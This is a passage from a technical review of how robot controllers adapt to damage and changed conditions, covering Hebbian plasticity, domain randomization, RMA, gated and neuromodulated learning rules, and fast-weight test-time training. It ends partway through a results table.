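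These tests used the same bodies as training, so a plastic network had little to adapt to. Dittrich and colleagues think oscillating weights may have helped the plastic networks adapt in the leg-damage test, where those networks beat PPO only on unfamiliar damage. But the weights oscillated in every plastic network in that test, so the test had no plastic network with settled weights for comparison. Evolution may have favored oscillation because several bodies need different gaits and no single fixed set of weights works for all of them.

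Ferigo and colleagues found a larger benefit under damage. Halfway through each trial, each block in a soft robot had a 50% chance of going limp. The plastic robots then moved faster than the fixed-weight ones with both body shapes and all three sets of sensors. The fixed-weight networks had no memory, so they could not store information about the change in the body. But similar damage had occurred throughout evolution, with different blocks affected each time, so the result shows that plastic networks can be better at handling a kind of damage they have trained for. This differs from the PPO comparison.

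These comparisons all took place in simulation. The beetle robot is the only physical walker here on which a plastic network was compared with alternatives, and those did not include PPO, the strongest alternative in simulation on familiar bodies.

### Where the skill is, and why it can still be lost

Dittrich and colleagues started the same evolved rules from five different sets of random weights, and each time the weights ended up in the same region or the same oscillating pattern. This suggests that the weights don't store what a robot has learned, because robots with different experiences should then end up with different weights. In another test, a half-cheetah ran into a hanging 50-kilogram pendulum, which it had never encountered in training. Its weights changed briefly as it recovered, then returned almost exactly to their earlier values. That is useful for a robot that has to keep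 running, but it leaves no lasting record of the collision.

Normalization makes such records hard to keep, which is the opposite of consolidation. In the two-weight example, every step divides the old weights by 1.5, so after ten steps the effect of an earlier change shrinks to less than 2% of its original size.

The evolved coefficients encode the skill. Dittrich and colleagues showed this by evolving separate rules for running at 2, 4 and 6 meters per second. During a single run, they switched from the rules for 4 meters per second to those for 2, and later to those for 6. Each time, the weights settled into a new state that suited the new speed. An engineer could store any number of skills this way, with one set of coefficients for each. As with CLARE's adapters, new training would not change the old sets, but the robot would need some way to choose the right one.

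A robot with only one set of coefficients could still forget. Teaching the beetle robot to climb, for example, would mean evolving the same 21,760 parameters further, and a score for climbing alone would not preserve the values needed for walking. Nisioti and colleagues found that evolution strategies may forget less than PPO in some settings, but that benefit would come from the training method, not the changing weights. The walkers with damaged legs do not test for forgetting, because the rules were scored on all the training bodies together during evolution, which is equivalent to mixing the tasks.

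## Robots that adapt with their weights frozen

A robot can adapt to a heavy load or a slippery floor without changing any weights if its network infers the conditions from recent movement. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot to do this in *RMA*. It carried up to 12 kilograms, as much as the robot itself weighed, although the loads in training had not exceeded 6 kilograms. The beetle robot with plastic synapses outperformed only networks that had trained without any variation in the simulated physics. No experiment has compared evolved Hebbian rules with methods like RMA on the same physical robot.

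### Domain randomization

Domain randomization trains a policy in many versions of a simulator, each with randomly drawn friction, masses and other physical properties. If e is the list of properties and ρ the distribution they come from, training maximizes the average

J(π) = E_{e∼ρ} [ R(π, e) ]

Here R(π, e) is the expected total reward of policy π in a simulator with properties e. If the ranges are wide enough, the physical robot is like another variation of the simulator.

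Training on such a wide range of conditions makes a policy without memory more cautious. Suppose a joint should move 1 degree per step, but in half of the training runs a hidden load reduces each movement by 2 degrees. The right command is 1 degree without the load and 3 degrees with it. A network whose only input is the desired movement has to send the same command in both cases. The best compromise is 2 degrees, which is always off by 1 degree.

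A network that stores its last command and the resulting movement can do better. Its first command, 2, moves the joint by either 2 degrees or 0. The network subtracts the movement from the command to get d, and can send 1 + d from then on. The weights that perform this arithmetic stay fixed while the stored value of d changes.

A recurrent network can store such a value in its hidden state, the activity it feeds back into itself. But training favors this only if d varies, because if d were always 0, a network that didn't store it would score just as well.

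### Memory on a two-legged robot

Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, tested the combination of memory and randomization on Cassie, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics. They trained ten LSTMs and ten memoryless networks with randomization, and the same numbers without it. Randomization varied 61 properties, including the mass and damping of the joints and the position of the pelvis's center of mass. The next table gives the average time the robot kept walking, with each test stopped at 40 seconds:

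| Network | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, randomized | 40.0 s | 40 s |
| LSTM, not randomized | 23.5 s | 11.7 s |
| Memoryless, randomized | 22.1 s | Not tested |
| Memoryless, not randomized | 14.8 s | 12.3 s |

The simulated tests drew properties from the training ranges, which favored the randomized networks. The physical robot is the better test. On it, all ten randomized LSTMs walked for the full 40 seconds, compared with two of the ten LSTMs and one of the ten memoryless networks trained without randomization. The randomized memoryless networks shook so much that Siekmann and colleagues did not risk running them on the robot.

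Without randomization, the LSTMs earned much higher rewards in training than the memoryless networks, but they did no better on the robot. They had overfitted the simulator, and the beetle robot's LSTM may have done the same. Leung and colleagues note that the simulated beetle's mass was distributed more symmetrically than the real one's. Siekmann and colleagues suspected a similar error in Cassie's center of mass and randomized it over an especially wide range. Randomizing the beetle's mass distribution in the same way might have enabled the robot to walk with its LSTM.

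To find out what the hidden state contained, Siekmann and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the physical properties from it. Its estimates of the center of mass's front-to-back position were off by 31% on average for an LSTM trained with randomization and 62% for one trained without. Randomization gave no such advantage for most of the other properties. The researchers suggest that a single gait could tolerate the whole range of joint masses and damping, so the LSTM did not need to identify them. The test shows that the hidden state contained information about the center of mass, but not that the LSTM used that information to walk.

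Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, also found that memory helps only with suitable training. At first, a memoryless network controlling a simulated four-legged robot withstood sideways pushes better than two LSTMs. After the researchers added random pushes to training, the LSTM trained on longer sequences became the most robust. It reliably recovered from pushes of about three times the robot's weight, although training pushes were at most 0.23 times the robot's weight in each direction. The comparison seems to use one network of each type, so it is weaker evidence than the Cassie study.

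### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) uses separate networks to control walking and to estimate the conditions the robot is walking in. Kumar and colleagues trained both networks entirely in simulation for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with three motors in each leg.

In the first phase, the simulator supplies information that a real robot would not have, called privileged information. It consists of 17 numbers for the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder network μ compresses these to eight numbers, and the policy uses the result:

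z_t = μ(e_t)

a_t = π(x_t, a_{t−1}, z_t)

Here x_t contains the sensor readings and a_t contains the target angles for the 12 joints. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, so z comes to represent the information about the conditions that helps the robot walk.

In the second phase, an adaptation module φ learns to estimate z from the last 50 sensor readings and commands, which cover half a second:

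ẑ_t = φ(x_{t−50}, a_{t−50}, …, x_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

The loss is the squared difference between ẑ and the true z, which the simulator can calculate. As in DAgger, the robot walks using the module's own estimates during this phase, including the poor early ones, so the module also learns from unsteady walking.

A robot's recent movement reveals the conditions it is operating in because a joint rarely ends up exactly where the policy sends it. When a joint of the A1 is still, its motor's torque is 55 times the gap in radians between the commanded and actual angles. A joint holding up a load of 5.5 newton-meters therefore stops 0.1 radians short, or nearly 6 degrees. A motor at 90% strength leaves the same gap under a load of only 4.95 newton-meters. The robot can't distinguish these two cases from the gap alone, but it doesn't need to, because commanding an angle 0.1 radians farther corrects both.

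This may be one reason why estimating z worked better than estimating the 17 numbers directly. Kumar and colleagues compared both with other methods in simulation, using conditions slightly beyond the training ranges:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy given the true z | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Domain randomization alone | 62.4% |
| Estimating the 17 numbers | 56.5% |
| RMA without the adaptation module | 52.1% |
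| Adjusting z by trial runs | 41.7% |

On the physical robot, the module updated its estimate ten times a second while the policy sent a hundred commands a second. The robot crossed a memory-foam mattress in every trial and, with plastic on its feet, an oily plastic sheet in 90%. It descended stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although it had not trained on stairs. When the researchers threw a 5-kilogram weight onto its back, the body dipped and the estimate jumped. The knee torques then settled at a higher level, and the gait returned to roughly its earlier rhythm.

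The robot began to sag under 8 kilograms when it used the manufacturer's controller. When it used RMA without the adaptation module, it mostly stayed upright with heavier loads but did not move forward. Kumar and colleagues did not test domain randomization alone on the robot because they wanted to avoid damaging it. That method had beaten RMA without the module by 10 points in simulation, so the benefit of adding adaptation to randomization is probably smaller than it appears from the physical tests. The robot was also blind, and sudden drops on stairs sometimes made it fall.

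### Legged robots since then

Current legged robots use the same techniques. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a related method from 2020, in which a student policy that receives only its own recent sensor readings imitates a teacher trained with privileged information. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a physical Unitree Go2 adapted within half a second and kept walking with a fully locked leg and a 5-kilogram load, where methods without adaptation failed. The locked-leg trials on the gecko robot did not include a comparison with methods that lack adaptation.

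Engineers still have to decide what to randomize, and sometimes they discover what they missed only when they test the real robot. *HuMBLE* (2026) reports that a humanoid Unitree G1 first walked with overly stiff ankles, so the researchers added rougher ground to its training. For another humanoid, Atlas R1, they randomized joint friction because its ankle mechanism tends to stick. *Beyond Robustness* (2025) trained a four-legged robot to carry a load that slides around, and varied motor strength and command delays as well as masses. *SENSE-STEP* (2026) varied the force of the suction cups on a soft robot's feet. Language models can now make some of these choices. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a system called DrEureka chose rewards and randomization settings that matched those designed by people.

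### A stored map of gaits

A robot can also prepare many ways of walking in advance and choose among them after it is damaged. Cully, Clune and colleagues did this with a six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014). Its gaits came from 36 parameters that set the rhythm of its joints, not from a neural network.

Before the robot was deployed, an algorithm simulated millions of gaits on an undamaged body. It sorted them by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, in steps of 25%, and kept the fastest gait of each type. Six legs with five levels each give 15,625 possible types, and the resulting map contained gaits for about 13,000 of them, with their predicted speeds.

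When the robot's performance drops, it searches the map:

1. Choose a gait that has a high predicted speed or an uncertain one.
2. Try it, and measure the actual speed with the onboard camera.
3. Correct the prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar gaits.
4. Repeat until a tested gait exceeds 90% of the highest speed still predicted.

The third step makes the search fast because when a gait that relies on the broken leg fails, the robot lowers its predictions for all similar gaits and does not need to try them.

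Cully and colleagues damaged a walking robot by shortening, disconnecting or removing one leg, or by removing two. The damage slowed a standard hand-designed gait from 0.24 meters per second to between 0.03 and 0.05. The search found gaits with median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 meters per second, typically after eight trials and about a minute.

Building the map did not require predicting any particular injury. But the robot had to measure its own speed, which amounts to having a reward during deployment, and it had to survive the failed trials. Kumar and colleagues designed RMA to avoid such trials because a four-legged robot on rocks could fall and damage itself.

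### Correcting the commands of a frozen policy

In November 2026 Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to large pretrained policies, including VLAs, in a method called RoboAda. It changes only the commands the policy sends, whereas some other methods for large models rewrite weights during operation. RoboAda assumes that the planned motion is still right and that the robot now responds differently to commands.

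After each run of commands, a model of the normal robot calculates ν, the command that would have made the normal robot move as observed. If the robot moved half as far as it should have, ν is half of x, the command that was sent. RoboAda then weighs three hypotheses for each direction of movement. The first is that the robot is unchanged (ν = x), and the second is that it scales and shifts every command (ν = ax + b). The third adds terms that depend on the robot's state, which can represent a load that appears when the gripper closes. RoboAda gives more weight to a hypothesis that accurately predicts new values of ν before being fitted to them.

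The next command minimizes the expected error under these weights. With only the first two hypotheses, and with a and b known exactly, the command for a planned motion p is

x = ( w₀ p + w₁ a (p − b) ) / ( w₀ + w₁ a² )

RoboAda changes p little until the evidence is clear. For example, suppose a = 0.5 and b = 0. If the weights w₀ and w₁ are equal, RoboAda sends 1.2p. As w₁ approaches 1, it sends nearly 2p, the full correction.

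Zhang and colleagues tested five policies under eleven physical changes, such as weak joints, delayed commands and hidden loads. RoboAda raised their average success rate from 27.8% to 62.9%. When objects were 100 times as heavy as usual (typically 2.3 kilograms), success rose from 59.0% to 72.4%. When the robot's response to commands was scaled, estimates of that response reached the true value within four to six runs of 16 commands. Gains were smaller under random noise, which has no consistent pattern to correct.

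Zhang and colleagues' claim that a change need not resemble anything seen before deployment is partly true. They tuned RoboAda on synthetic robots that scaled commands by 0.25 to 1.6 and shifted them by up to 0.2, and several of the tests fell within these ranges. But RoboAda also raised success from 36.3% to 65.1% under joint friction and gravity errors that another group had designed.

They also built an RMA-style method for one of the policies. It succeeded in 44.8% of trials, compared with 33.0% for the frozen policy and 69.6% for RoboAda. This is little evidence of how well RMA works on legged robots, because RMA trains the policy itself to use the estimate, and here the policy was already fixed. All the RoboAda experiments were in simulation.

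### Comparison with plastic networks

The next table compares these methods with the Hebbian network on the beetle robot:

| Method | Simulated training | Specified in advance | Time to adapt | Physical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian network | 256 million steps | Flat ground, intact body | Not measured | Three networks, 20 seconds each |
| Randomized LSTM on Cassie | 50 million steps | Ranges for 61 properties | Not measured | Ten networks, all walked |
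| RMA | 1.28 billion steps | Ranges for load, friction and motors | Under a second | Many surfaces, often five trials each |
| Gait map | Millions of gaits | How to classify gaits | About a minute | 240 runs on the six-legged robot |
| RoboAda | 1,200 runs of a normal robot, plus synthetic changes | Forms that a change can take | 64 to 96 commands | None |

In the table, each LSTM on Cassie used about a fifth as many training steps as the beetle's Hebbian network. This does not support Leung and colleagues' argument that randomization makes training longer, although the robots and simulators differ. RMA needed more steps but took only 27 hours on an ordinary desktop computer with one graphics chip. By 2022, according to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, researchers could train a four-legged robot for rough ground in about twenty minutes by simulating thousands of copies of it at once.

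The strongest argument for the Hebbian network is that its designers had to foresee so little. RMA coped with loads and surfaces beyond its training, but only after training on a wide range of others. Plastic networks have no clear advantage in speed, since Najarro and Risi's simulated robot walked well within 80 time steps, but RMA also adapts in a fraction of a second.

*Synaptic motor adaptation* (Schmidgall and Hays, 2023) came closest to a comparison on equal terms. It gave two controllers for a simulated four-legged robot the same privileged information in training. One was RMA, and the other used the information to control how strongly its connections changed as the robot walked, later estimating this control signal from recent movement. Averaged over six conditions, including rough ground and altered friction, RMA scored 6.8 and the plastic network 6.9. A plastic network without the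 control signal scored about 6.0, as did a network with fixed weights and no adaptation.

The near tie does not support Schmidgall and Hays's argument that RMA is limited because it changes only the policy's input and not its weights. Their own network's weights became unstable in long runs, so they multiplied each weight change by exp(1/t) − 1, where t is the time since the start. This factor falls from 1.7 at t = 1 to 0.01 at t = 100, so their weights also stop changing much after a while. Their network should therefore respond poorly to a load that arrives late, whereas RMA keeps updating its estimate.

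The study also used spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses, and trained the learning rules by gradient descent, so it does not show how the beetle's evolved rules would compare with RMA. The fairest test of evolved rules is still Palm and colleagues' comparison with an LSTM, which had no clear winner on the unfamiliar body. Leung and colleagues plan to combine plasticity with randomization. They cite work by Di Giuro and colleagues in which a recurrent network with randomization generalized best to unfamiliar four-legged bodies, so a plastic network would have to outperform recurrence with randomization.

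## Learning rules that decide when to change

The Hebbian weights in the walking robots changed at every step, whether or not anything was wrong. Other learning rules use a signal, such as prediction error or reward, to control when and how much weights change. Sawada and Tani (2026), in *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning*, used prediction error in this way on a humanoid robot that learned arm movements while a person guided it. With this signal, in tests on recorded movements, the network remembered some earlier movements that it forgot when the learning rate was constant. Similar signals have helped simulated robots adapt to unfamiliar conditions, but none of these experiments tested a robot for both catastrophic forgetting and out-of-distribution failure.

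### A robot taught by hand

The robot, Torobo, has two arms that yield when a person pushes them. A teacher guided the arms through three repeating movements, each lasting about 2.6 seconds. In movement A, both arms swing outward and back. In movement B, the left hand rises about 50 centimeters while the right hand descends. Movement C is the mirror image of B.

The controller is a recurrent network that predicts the position and orientation of both hands as 14 numbers. The robot uses this prediction as a command and moves its hands to match. The network has latent variables, internal values that it adjusts to fit what the hands have just done. Earlier versions froze the weights after training and adjusted only the latent variables. Sawada and Tani started with random weights and let both the weights and the latent variables change 20 times a second, with no separate training phase.

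Each update reduces a loss called variational free energy:

F = D_KL( q(z|X) ‖ p(z) ) − E_q[ log p(X|z) ]

Here X is the last 500 sensor readings, or 25 seconds of movement, and z is the set of latent variables. The network's prior distribution over z is p(z), and q(z|X) is its estimate of z after fitting the readings. The first term is large when the network can predict the readings only by moving q(z|X) far from p(z). The second is large when the network predicts the readings badly.

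An update consists of ten small optimization steps. The first five change only the latent variables, and the last five also change the weights. The weights follow the gradient of F, so the network does not use a local Hebbian plasticity rule.

At a constant learning rate, the network overwrites earlier movements for the same reason the two-weight controller forgot task A. The loss covers only the last 25 seconds, so it doesn't penalize the network for forgetting a movement that has dropped out of that window.

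### The gate

Sawada and Tani's remedy multiplies the learning rate α by a gain g between 0 and 1:

g = 1 / (1 + exp( −(s − λ)/T ))

The signal s is the natural logarithm of the free energy, averaged over the 25-second window. The gain is close to 1 when s is well above the threshold λ and close to 0 when it is well below. T sets how sharp the transition is. Half a second of bad predictions makes up only 2% of the window, so the gate mostly responds to errors that are very large or last a while.

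With a single threshold, the signal crossed back and forth 718 times in an average session. Sawada and Tani therefore used two thresholds. Learning can switch on when s rises above −7 and can switch off when s falls below −9. On the original scale, the error that starts learning is about seven times the error that stops it. Between the thresholds, the gain depends on whether learning is already on. For example, with T = 0.1 and s = −8, the gain is almost 1 if learning is on and almost 0 if it is off. Using two thresholds reduced the number of switches to 54 per session.

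### What the network kept

For a controlled comparison, Sawada and Tani assembled recorded movements into ten sequences, each equivalent to five minutes of teaching. They trained five networks with different random weights on each sequence, which gave 50 sessions per method. After every fifth update, the network generated 3,000 steps of movement without input, and a separate program identified the movements.

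In the next table, coverage is the share of these tests in which all three movements appeared. Retention is how often a movement the network had encountered earlier appeared after that movement had left the 25-second window.

| Learning rate | Coverage | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | 45.9% | 23.1% |
| Constant | 18.9% | 0.0% |
| Constant, equal to the gate's average | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| Gate's values in random order | 21.3% | 0.5% |
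| Gate's values in reverse order | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Gate's values shifted by half a session | 17.1% | 2.2% |

With a retention of zero, the constant-rate network could have produced all three movements only while all three were still in its window. In the last four rows, neither a lower average rate nor the gate's own values applied at the wrong times helped, so the benefit came from matching the learning rate to the error.

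The gated network still produced a movement in 30.9% of tests more than 40 seconds after it had left the window, compared with 27.9% in the first 2.5 seconds. Long absences can occur only later in a session, when the network has learned more, so the slight rise probably doesn't mean that memories improved with time. The gated network was slightly less accurate. Its hand positions were off by 40 millimeters on average, compared with 36 at the constant rate. Two human demonstrations differed by 24 millimeters on average.

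Part of the benefit may come from the gate offsetting an effect of the optimizer. Adam rescales its steps, so even small errors can cause sizable weight changes. In plain gradient descent, steps shrink along with the gradient, and the gate may partly restore this behavior. The size of this effect is unclear because Sawada and Tani used an Adam setting that limits the rescaling of very small gradients and did not test plain gradient descent.

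They did test synaptic intelligence, a method that penalizes changes to important weights. Its retention was at most 0.4% at penalty strengths that still allowed learning. However, their version pulls important weights toward their random initial values, because the teaching has no task boundaries at which to choose new reference values. The usual version pulls them toward values that encode a learned task, so this comparison provides little evidence about consolidation.

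On the physical robot, Sawada and Tani ran four five-minute sessions with the gate. By the end of each session, the network could generate all three movements without input. They did not run the constant-rate version on the robot, so the evidence that the gate reduces forgetting comes from the recordings. The tests did not prompt the network for a particular movement, so it may have stored a movement in its weights that did not appear in a test, and it could not necessarily produce on command the ones that did. The program that identified movements also accepted nearly all of them when they were played backward.

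### A third factor

A three-factor rule combines the activity of the two connected neurons, as in a Hebbian rule, with a signal M from elsewhere in the network or body:

Δw = M × E

E is an eligibility trace, a fading record of how active the two neurons have recently been together. It is useful because a reward often arrives after the activity that led to it. In animal experiments, dopamine affected synapses that had been active up to about a second earlier. If M is zero, the weight stays the same, and if M is negative, the change reverses. Sawada and Tani's gate works similarly, but multiplies a gradient instead of a Hebbian trace.

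In 2008, Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios*, let evolution decide whether such a signal was worth having. Evolution could add two kinds of neuron to a network. Standard neurons pass on activity, while modulatory neurons only control the plasticity of the neurons they connect to. The connection from neuron j to neuron i changes by

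Δw = tanh(m_i / 2) · η (A o_j o_i + B o_j + C o_i + D)

m_i is the total modulatory signal that reaches neuron i, and o_j and o_i are the activities of neurons j and i. The part in parentheses is the ABCD rule, which here uses one set of coefficients for the whole network. Each receiving neuron has its own gate, so one part of the network can learn while another stays the same.

The networks controlled a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. One arm held a large reward and the other a small one, and the large reward moved about every 50 trips. In a harder maze with two turns, the large reward could be in any of four places. Networks with modulatory neurons did only slightly better in the simple maze, but they did far better in the harder one and scored close to the maximum.

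Soltoggio and colleagues then switched off modulation in the successful networks. The agents still drove along corridors without crashing, but most could turn in only one direction, and none could learn where the reward was. They also did worse than networks that had evolved without modulation, so the modulatory neurons were integral to how the successful networks worked. The maze had discrete steps and three possible actions, which made it far simpler than controlling a robot's joints.

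### Training the fixed and changing parts together

Evolution had worked mainly on small networks. In *Differentiable plasticity*, Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018) showed that gradient descent can train plastic networks with about two million parameters. They split each connection into a weight w, which is fixed within each episode, and a changing part αH, where H is a Hebbian trace that starts each episode at zero and α scales its effect. Between episodes, gradient descent adjusts w, α and the trace's learning rate, which requires tracking the effect of every change in H through the episode.

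In one test, Miconi and colleagues had networks memorize two 50-bit patterns and complete one of them from a fragment. A plastic network with 51 neurons learned the task in about 2,000 episodes, while an LSTM with 2,050 neurons took about 500,000 and still solved it imperfectly. They acknowledge that Hebbian networks are known to suit this kind of task, so the gap is probably much smaller on other tasks.

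In this version, the trace changes whenever the neurons are active. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, added a signal M that the network itself produces as one of its outputs. The full update is

x_j(t) = tanh( Σ_i [ w_ij + α_ij H_ij(t) ] x_i(t−1) )

H_ij(t+1) = clip( H_ij(t) + M(t) E_ij(t) )

E_ij(t+1) = (1 − η) E_ij(t) + η x_i(t−1) x_j(t)

The first line calculates the activity x_j of neuron j from its inputs. The second adds the eligibility trace E to H in proportion to M, and "clip" keeps H between −1 and 1. In the third, E fades at rate η while new joint activity adds to it.

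For example, let η = 0.1 and α = 2, and suppose both neurons have an activity of 1 for one step. E rises to 0.1 and fades to about 0.035 over the next ten steps. If M is then 1 for one step, H rises by 0.035 and the connection's total weight by 0.07. If M stays at zero, the trace fades and the connection does not change.

In one task, the network had to use rewards to learn which of four random patterns was the target. Networks with the signal learned the task, while plastic networks without it and networks with fixed weights both failed. The gain was much smaller in text prediction, where the signal and the plastic connections together lowered an LSTM's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 104.3 to 102.5. None of the tasks involved a robot.

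This design protects w during an episode because only H changes. But it discards H at the end, so the network loses anything it learned in the episode. To keep what it learned, engineers would have to train w again, which could overwrite older skills.

### Spiking networks

Local learning rules also suit spiking networks. A typical spiking neuron adds up its input, leaks some of it away, and sends a brief pulse when the total passes a threshold. Neuromorphic chips are designed for such networks and can run them on very little power. In *The More the Merrier*, Eames, Kannan and colleagues (2026) ran all the networks for a camera-guided robot arm together on Intel's Loihi 2 research chip, using milliwatts of power. They also had an equivalent network insert a plug in simulation, and tested the core parts on a real robot. *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based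 Learning* (2025) mentions earlier chips that controlled a drone and a seven-jointed arm, but notes that neuromorphic chips typically restrict the kinds of neuron a designer can use.

Schmidgall and Hays used a three-factor rule in Synaptic Motor Adaptation, the spiking controller that nearly tied with RMA on a simulated four-legged robot. Their rule starts from the timing of pulses. A connection normally strengthens if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires shortly after. Each connection keeps a separate trace for each case, and each receiving neuron has a signal for each trace:

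Δw = m⁺ E⁺ + m⁻ E⁻

As in RMA, the signals m⁺ and m⁻ come from the simulator's privileged information during training and from the robot's recent movement after training. They therefore depend on the robot's operating conditions, not on surprise or reward.

The signals accounted for the benefit. When motor strength varied by up to 20%, the robot scored 5.7 with them, 4.2 with the same kind of plasticity but no signals, and 4.5 with fixed weights. RMA scored 5.1. However, the trained signals did not stop the weight changes when they should have. Without the factor that shrinks all changes over time, the weights drifted toward two extremes. Schmidgall and Hays suggest this happened because training tracked the effects of a change for too short a period, only 30 time steps. They have yet to try the method on a real robot or a neuromorphic chip.

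### A plasticity rule on a small chip

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built hardware for a simpler rule in *FireFly-P*. They used evolution to find the ABCD coefficients for each connection in a spiking network. The rule uses fading traces of each neuron's pulses instead of its activity. It has no third factor, so the weights change all the time. The network runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. One part of the chip computes the network's output while another updates the weights.

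Li and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged ant to walk in 8 directions and a simulated half-cheetah to run at 8 speeds, then tested each on 72 others. They also had a simulated arm reach for random positions. The plastic networks did better on all three tasks than spiking networks with fixed weights. They also say that the method lets a robot compensate for a failed leg, but they report no separate result for this. They did not compare the plastic networks with a network that has memory, so the study does not change the conclusions from the earlier Hebbian robots.

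With a network of 128 hidden neurons, the chip takes 8 microseconds to compute an output and update the weights, and uses 0.713 watts according to the design software. A robot that needs 100 commands a second has 10,000 microseconds for each, so the chip is far faster than necessary. Updating weights on board therefore need not take much time or power, at least in a small network. A version with 1,024 hidden neurons for recognizing handwritten digits processed 32 images a second, or one every 31,000 microseconds, though part of that difference may be because each image takes many time steps.

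### A learned modulator

Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *NeuMoSync*, trained a separate module to control every neuron in a network. They tested it only on image classification, not on robots. For each image, the module sets four numbers per neuron. Two of them determine the neuron's weights:

w = a θ + b φ

θ stands for the ordinary weights, which gradient descent changes quickly, and φ is a slowly moving average of them. The module sets a and b, so it can make a neuron rely more on recent or older learning. The other two numbers adjust the neuron's response.

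This mainly preserved the network's ability to learn. On a long series of tasks involving memorizing random labels for photographs, NeuMoSync reached 64.7% accuracy, compared with 38.2% for continual backpropagation, the method that replaced units in the simulated ant. Performance fell sharply when each neuron learned its own fixed settings without the module.

When the task changed and errors jumped, the module reduced a, which made the network rely less on its most recent weights. Sawada and Tani's gate speeds up learning in response to errors, whereas reducing a with plain gradient descent would slow learning in θ, because a also scales the gradient. A learned modulator can therefore learn a response to sudden errors that its designers did not specify.

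NeuMoSync does not prevent forgetting by itself. To test retention, Razavi Rohani and colleagues added a replay store of 4,000 examples. On one set of photographs, the combination reached 18.9% accuracy on old tasks, compared with 7.4% for replay alone and 25.0% for a method designed to protect old tasks.

### When the gate is wrong

A gate could in principle address both failures by allowing change in unfamiliar conditions and preventing it in familiar ones. But the gate opens when the network is learning something new, which is also when old skills are most at risk. In the two-weight controller, the large error on task B would open the gate, w1 would fall as before, and task A would be lost. Sawada and Tani's gate applies the same gain to every weight, so although it can prevent unnecessary changes, it cannot direct necessary ones away from important weights. Gates for individual neurons,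 as in the maze networks, could do this if they were trained to select which neurons to protect.

The thresholds also have to be right. When Sawada and Tani set the lower one to −10, retention fell to between 0.3% and 6.8%, because the error rarely became small enough to switch learning off. With the upper one at −6, the networks never produced all three movements, and 84% to 95% of their output was unrecognizable. In preliminary runs the signal had stayed below about −6.5, so learning probably could not restart once it had stopped. Both settings are within one unit of the signal's normal range, and a different robot or task would probably need new thresholds.

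Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, describes a similar problem in a system that learns to name objects in images. The system measures how unfamiliar an image is by comparing it with stored examples. Before Mouchon calibrated this measure, a new image scored 0.39 on a scale where 1 means completely new, so the system treated it as partly familiar and began to make things up about it. In a related image classifier, Mouchon used surprise to decide which examples to store. This halved the storage, but the classifier remembered old classes because of replay. With full replay, accuracy on the oldest classes was 84.2% with surprise-based selection and 83.7% without it, compared with about 66% without replay.

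Even an accurate measure of surprise can be the wrong signal for a robot. A faulty sensor that produces random readings would keep prediction error high, so the gate would stay open although there was nothing to learn. But if a weak motor always leaves an arm 5 centimeters short of a cup, a network may learn to predict that movement accurately. The low error would then close the gate while the robot kept missing the cup.

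## Large robot models with weights that change during operation

In *RoboTTT* (2026), Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues gave a large robot policy fast weights, which change at every time step while the robot works. The policy scored 79% on average across three assembly tasks, compared with 42% without fast weights. The fast weights serve as a memory of the current attempt, and RoboTTT resets them before the next one. New updates can overwrite what the weights stored earlier, and three follow-up studies from autumn 2026 got better results by adding other kinds of memory. None of the experiments with these memories involved a damaged robot. Only one robot faced changed physics, and it adapted through a different mechanism.

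### Two loops

A network with fast weights also has slow weights, which change only in training. In RoboTTT, slow weights convert the information at each time step into three lists of numbers: a key, a value and a query. The fast weights W form a small network f_W that should return the value when it receives the key. At time step t, they take one step of gradient descent toward doing so:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η ∇_W ‖f_W(k_t) − v_t‖²

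The updated network then receives the query, and the policy uses its answer to choose the next movements:

o_t = f_{W_t}(q_t)

For example, suppose a robot has just tightened the screw on a toy car's roof. The key might stand for "roof screw" and the value for "tightened". A later query about the roof screw would bring back "tightened", even if the camera's view looks the same as before. (In practice training chooses the keys and values, and they need not have such readable meanings.)

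This inner loop can run while the robot operates because its loss uses only keys and values that come from the robot's own observations and actions, and requires no demonstrator or reward. Researchers call the method test-time training (TTT).

The outer loop runs only in training. It goes through a demonstration, lets the fast weights change at every step, and compares the policy's actions with the demonstrated ones. Gradient descent then adjusts W_0, the initial fast weights, and the slow weights that produce the keys, values and queries. This trains the policy to store information that helps it match the demonstrated actions.

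The memory stays the same size however long the robot works. A policy that stored and searched every past key and value would take longer to make each decision as the task went on.

### Three assembly tasks

Jiang and colleagues started from GR00T N1.7, a newer version of the N1.5 model that forgot old tasks on LIBERO. They added a small fast-weight network to each of the 16 layers that produce its movements. Each network's output is multiplied by a learned gate that starts near zero, so the additions hardly affect the pretrained policy at first. They trained only these additions, on sequences of up to about 8,000 time steps, or four and a half minutes at 30 steps per second. Most large robot policies use only the current observation or a few recent ones.

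The robot had two arms and four cameras. In one task it attached a roof and a wheel to a toy car with a drill. In another it assembled electrical circuits, with 20 layouts in training and 60 others in testing. The third task, Gear Bot, had ten stages and took about five minutes. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned each policy separately for each task, on five to eight hours of demonstrations. The next table shows how often each policy completed the whole task:

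| Policy | Toy car | Circuit | Gear Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTTT | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 2 of 10 |
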